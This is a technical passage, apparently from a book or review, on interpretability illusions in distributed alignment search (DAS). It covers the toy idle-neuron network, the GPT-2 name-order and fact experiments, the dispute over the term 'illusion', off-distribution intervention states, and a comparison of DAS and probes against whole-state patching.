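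## When a copied part has an effect the network does not produce by itself

The birth-year probe found a direction that predicts a property but has no effect. The reverse error is also possible. Copying a value along a direction can change the output exactly as predicted, even though the network does not normally pass the property along that direction. DAS is especially prone to this error because it searches for directions that have an effect.

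### Two idle neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that returns its input x unchanged. It has three hidden neurons, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also holds x, but the output ignores it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second is dormant: changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

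| Part copied | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The entire state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The halfway direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and base states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose projection onto this direction is 4/√2, so the copy adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. Along this direction, the difference between the inputs comes from h1, and the effect on the output comes from h2. Copying either neuron alone has no effect on the output, but copying along the halfway direction gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%.

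### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced much of how the model predicts this name using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. Heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to copy the other name. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that processes each position separately, but it seemed to contribute very little.

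The researchers trained two DAS directions for the order of the names, one among these 3,072 neurons and the other in the residual stream after layer 8. They copied values between sentences that differed only in name order, and tested on names, objects, places and templates absent from the training data. A successful copy makes the model prefer "John". In the table, a drop of 100% would leave the two names equally likely, and a negative drop means the preference for "Mary" grew.

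| Part copied | Drop in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, limited to what three key later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

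Copying the entire MLP slightly strengthens the preference for "Mary", yet copying one direction within it removes almost half of that preference.

Three tests suggest that the mechanism in the toy network is also at work here. The first is the comparison above between the direction and the whole component. The second removes the disconnected part of the direction, which lies in dimensions that cannot affect anything later. The MLP has at least 2,304 such dimensions because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when this part is removed, whereas the residual-stream direction loses little in the corresponding test. The third test shows that the disconnected part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders much better than the part that can affect the output.

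Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The MLP's output weights can produce almost any change in the residual stream, so a dormant direction is available, and the disconnected dimensions also carry some information about the signal. They still found such a direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, and its effect was even stronger.

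They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Copying along a DAS direction made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or copied the entire MLP. They also showed that such copies are closely related to small edits to the MLP's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

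### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. A network's inputs determine the directions in which its states vary, and there is no reason for these to exclude directions that later layers ignore. A genuine direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and a test that removes this part may reject a correct explanation.

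They illustrate this with the toy network's h3, which clearly carries x. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder from input 5 to input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h3.

The counterexample depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the ordinary copying formula requires, the copy has its full effect and the output is 5. This is the opposite of a footnote in the reply, which states that rescaling makes the loss larger. However, the halfway direction between the idle neurons also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because this network has a single output and both remainders lie along the same line. So the test cannot separate a real carrier from an idle mixture in the toy network. In GPT-2, where the remainder can lie anywhere in a space of up to 768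 dimensions, the test did distinguish the two DAS directions.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence from real models. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because DAS reached about 85% on Alpaca even in demanding tests. Their own search on the name task gave an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They traced the signal mainly to attention in layer 8, where it was spread across many heads. No single head gave an IIA above 0%, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%.

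They argue that the percentage drop can exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a copy lowers this to 50.25%, the model's preference for that name drops by about 50%, although almost nothing has changed. GPT-2's average preference, however, corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a drop of 46.7% would leave about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often carry the same signal, so three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

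The objection to the factual experiment is stronger because each DAS direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. A direction could therefore succeed by always producing the source's answer, which would show very little about where the model stores facts. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger, who led the original work on DAS and co-wrote the reply, is a co-author of this version.

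Both sides agree that GPT-2 does not rely on this MLP for the order of the names, but they disagree about what the direction found there represents. The MLP may contain two subspaces that carry the order and cancel each other out. The toy network can be read the same way, where the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes +4 to the change in output and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in GPT-2, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs and because random weights also produce such directions. They concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the halfway direction look like the one that really carries the information. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about "latent causal structure".

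On either view, the experiment is evidence of control but not of mediation. Copying along the MLP direction changes the output, but the MLP as a whole does not carry the effect that the order of the names normally has on the output.

### States that no input produces

The copy through the idle neurons sets h2 to 2, a value it never has on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such off-distribution states are, using three kinds of intervention:

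- adding the difference between two class averages to the state, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, in the same model
- copying a subspace found by Boundless DAS, in the price task described earlier

The paper compares the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the states in one collection would have to move to match those in the other. For all three methods, the edited states were farther from natural states than two collections of natural states were from each other.

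An unusual state is harmless for many purposes if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing its magnitude has no effect on the answer. An unusual state is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs.

The paper constructs a small example of a harmful change. A network reads four numbers, and its three neurons respond to them as follows, with negative results set to zero:

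n1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

n2 = b − 0.5

n3 = a + b − c − d

The answer is "A" if any neuron is active. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates n1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates n2. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no neurons. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A" as intended. But the only active neuron is n3, which no natural state activates. Someone who checked only the answer would think that the edit had worked through n1 or n2, as the natural A states do.

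A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives "A" when a separate context signal is weak, but gives a third answer, "C", when the signal is between 0.75 and 1. Natural states do not give "C" at that strength. Tests that use only weak signals would not reveal this error.

The first example is directly relevant to probe-based counterfactuals, because adding a difference of averages is close to moving a state along a probe direction. Even a moderate edit, equal to the average difference between the classes, can activate an unused pathway, and AlterRep with α = 4 moves many states much farther. Copying a real value limits the distance, but the problem can still occur, as in the example with the idle neurons. The edit there is (2, 2, 0), which is half as long as the full change in state, (4, 0, 4), so a check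 on distance alone could easily miss the problem.

To keep the edited states closer to natural ones, the paper adds a term to the DAS loss:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × (distance from a natural reference state)

The reference state is the average of natural states whose variables have the values the copy should produce. If a copy should leave p false and make q true, the reference is the average state on inputs where p is false and q is true. The distance term combines ordinary squared distance with cosine similarity, and ε sets its weight. In the price task, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

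In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the distance term alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting subspaces also worked better on a different set of classes. But this method needs natural examples of the intended combination, so it could not help with a city that is in both Japan and Europe. A smaller distance does not guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways, and the paper includes no general test for harmful changes.

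### Why a part can exceed the whole

Whole-state patching avoids one source of such effects because it doesn't combine parts of two states at the site and involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore use it as the reference for DAS, which often moves the output farther.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let g be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the state. If the later layers are roughly linear over a change of this size, then

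effect of copying the entire state ≈ g·Δ

effect of copying along d ≈ (g·d)(d·Δ)

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the individual effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output back. In the network with idle neurons, the halfway direction contributes +4, its perpendicular partner −4 and h3 +4, which add up to the whole effect of 4.

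Copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying the entire state because the part correctly isolates one variable. In the P AND Q network, with (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, copying the direction for p raises the output by 1.28. Copying the entire state raises it by only 0.68, because q also changes from 1 to 0, which lowers the output by 0.60.

But a part can also exceed the whole when the inputs differ only in the property of interest. Suppose g and Δ each have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, so they are about 78° apart. Copying the entire state has an effect of 0.2. So does copying along Δ, and so does copying along g. Now take the direction halfway between them. The cosine of its angle to each is √((1 + 0.2)/2), so its effect is

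(1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6

which is three times the effect of the whole. The perpendicular direction in the same plane has an effect of −(1 − 0.2)/2 = −0.4, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The halfway direction gains its extra effect by moving the state in a way that the change of input does not, and the perpendicular direction cancels that movement.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the general formula. If θ is the angle between g and Δ, and is less than 90°, then

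largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

With cos θ = 0.2, this gives ½(1 + 5) = 3, as above. The formula also holds for an average over many pairs if they share one gradient direction and θ is measured from the average change in state. At 90°, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying only the part along the halfway direction still does. This is the case of a disconnected direction combined with a dormant one.

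### Changing only the objective

The standard DAS loss is lower when the copied part has a larger effect. If copying the entire state gives the desired word a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11. Copying only a direction that raises the probability to 99% lowers the loss to 0.01. Training therefore favours a direction that has a larger effect than the network produces by itself.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final hidden state. The model computes the next word from this state, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. In 1,124 cases, they found that copying along some direction could exceed that effect, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them.

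They then repeated the training from the same starting points with other objectives. One was a squared error that penalizes effects smaller or larger than the full effect of changing the input. Another was CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026 because they thought that maximizing the probability of a word encourages overfitting. CDAS minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for all possible next words after the copy and those in the source run. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

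| Training objective | Median effect at the final state, as a multiple of the whole-state effect | Sites inside the network with an effect from DAS but none from the whole state (out of 4,630) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model | 4,300 |
| Squared error, aimed at the full effect of the input | Within about 3% of 1 | 4,354 |
| CDAS | 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model | 3,720 |

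Since only the objective changed, most of the excess at the final state comes from the objective. The angle θ also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, the median θ was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. The median difference between the predicted and measured maximum ranged from 2.1 to 5.6% across models.

A second property that works against the first, like q in the example above, does not explain these results. The original agreement pairs changed the noun as well as its number, such as "senators" for "minister". On new pairs that changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was still 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. The excess also remained on new examples. In the city and attribute tasks from RAVEL, DAS had a larger effect than the whole in 223 of 224 cases on test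 prompts. The excess was also larger in the larger models of each family.

### Sites the network does not use

The last column of the table covers positions inside six smaller models. A single hidden state in these models usually carries only part of the input's effect, because the model also uses other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compared DAS with whole-state patching at each site. They also measured how much each site added when they copied it together with one other part of the sentence, to avoid missing an effect that depends on two positions. They then used whichever effect was larger on the training pairs.

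Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than ordinary whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the 4,300 sites in the table, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even by this more generous measure. Most of these extra effects were small, with a median of 4% of the input's full effect, but one in ten was above 43%.

One example is a movie review that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the entire state from a negative review produced 9% of the full effect, while copying only the DAS direction produced 86%. The difference came mostly from attention, because the DAS edit made the last word draw more information from the position of "cherished" and copying the entire state did not. When the researchers fixed all later attention patterns at their values in the base run, the DAS effect fell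 to about 9%.

Across all sites, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the whole-state effect. Here, the copied value activated a route that is almost unused when the input itself changes.

CDAS doesn't prevent such effects inside the network, because its target is the output of the complete source run, even at a site that carries little of the difference between the inputs. The squared error has the same problem when its target is the input's full effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of patching the whole state at the same site as the target, the result stayed close to it.

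The difference between class averages, which involves no training on outputs, also had close to the whole-state effect in most tasks, as did the average gradient. But the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the whole-state effect, also without any training. The excess therefore depends on which direction a researcher copies, and DAS with cross-entropy tends to find the directions that produce it.

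The simple formula is less accurate here than at the final state. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the formula's predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on the formula, since both effects are measured directly.

### CausalGym with whole-state patching as the reference

CausalGym ranks DAS first by raw effect but often ranks probes above it after subtracting a control. At every model size, the median ratio of DAS's raw score to that of whole-state patching is between 2.1 and 3.1. In pythia-1b, the ratio of overall scores is about 2.5 for DAS and 0.87 for the probe.

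Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects the published probe scores on 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code, probes and differences of averages came close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks. DAS, which they retrained with the same code, still exceeded it on all 19 at each of the five model sizes they tested.

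The published scores therefore understate how much of the network's own effect a probe direction can carry. They also make DAS look better at locating properties than the evidence supports. In six rebuilt sets of results, DAS's entire lead over whole-state patching came from effects larger than those the network itself produced at the same places. With CausalGym's control subtracted, DAS had a higher median ratio than whole-state patching only in the two smallest models.

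The broader conclusions about where information travels are better supported. In sentences where "No" allows a later "any", copying the entire state reveals the same path that CausalGym describes. But in later layers, DAS still finds an effect at "No", even though copying the entire state there does almost nothing.

Benchmarks based on accuracy, such as RAVEL and MIB, can fail to detect that copying one direction has a larger effect than copying the entire state. If copying the entire state already gives the right answer on every test pair, a direction with three times the effect can't score any higher. In other cases, the difference does show up in accuracy. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where DAS had the larger effect, it was also significantly more accurate, with a median of 33% compared with 16% for copying the entire state.

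### Using the reference to judge DAS and probes

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval, and include the contribution of one other position if that makes it larger.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, do not count the excess as stronger evidence about the site.
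3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the copy with attention fixed. The complete check needs at most five patched runs per test pair. The table applies it to the movie review, with effects given as a share of the input's full effect:

| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | DAS with attention fixed |
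|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The DAS effect at "sweet" in layer 8 is close to the effect the network produces there by itself. At "cherished" the DAS effect is more than eight times as large as the network's own, and at "I" there is no sign that the network uses the site. The excess at the final state does not involve attention, because no attention layer follows it.

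The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. The halfway direction between the idle neurons would pass because it has exactly the same effect as copying the entire state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful would show an excess, because its effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Their tests for a disconnected part are therefore still useful alongside this one.

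These results also limit how far DAS can serve as a standard for probes. A probe direction with a third of the effect of the DAS direction may still carry everything the network passes through that site. A good probe direction can also be at a large angle to the DAS direction. When g and Δ are 80° apart, a direction that matches the change in state perfectly is 40° from the direction with the largest effect. The ridge probes for birth year and for the hidden Markov model were 26 to 29° from DAS, and this angle alone can't show which direction was closer to the one the network uses. The unregularized birth-year probe failed regardless of how it compares with DAS, because copying along its direction did not bring the answers closer to the intended decade.

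Researchers can compare both the probe and DAS with whole-state patching when the base and source inputs differ only in the property. If the inputs also differ in other ways, as cities do, copying the entire state changes too much to be the standard. DAS can still help in that case if its training includes answers that should stay the same, but a larger effect alone is no reason to prefer the DAS direction to the probe's.
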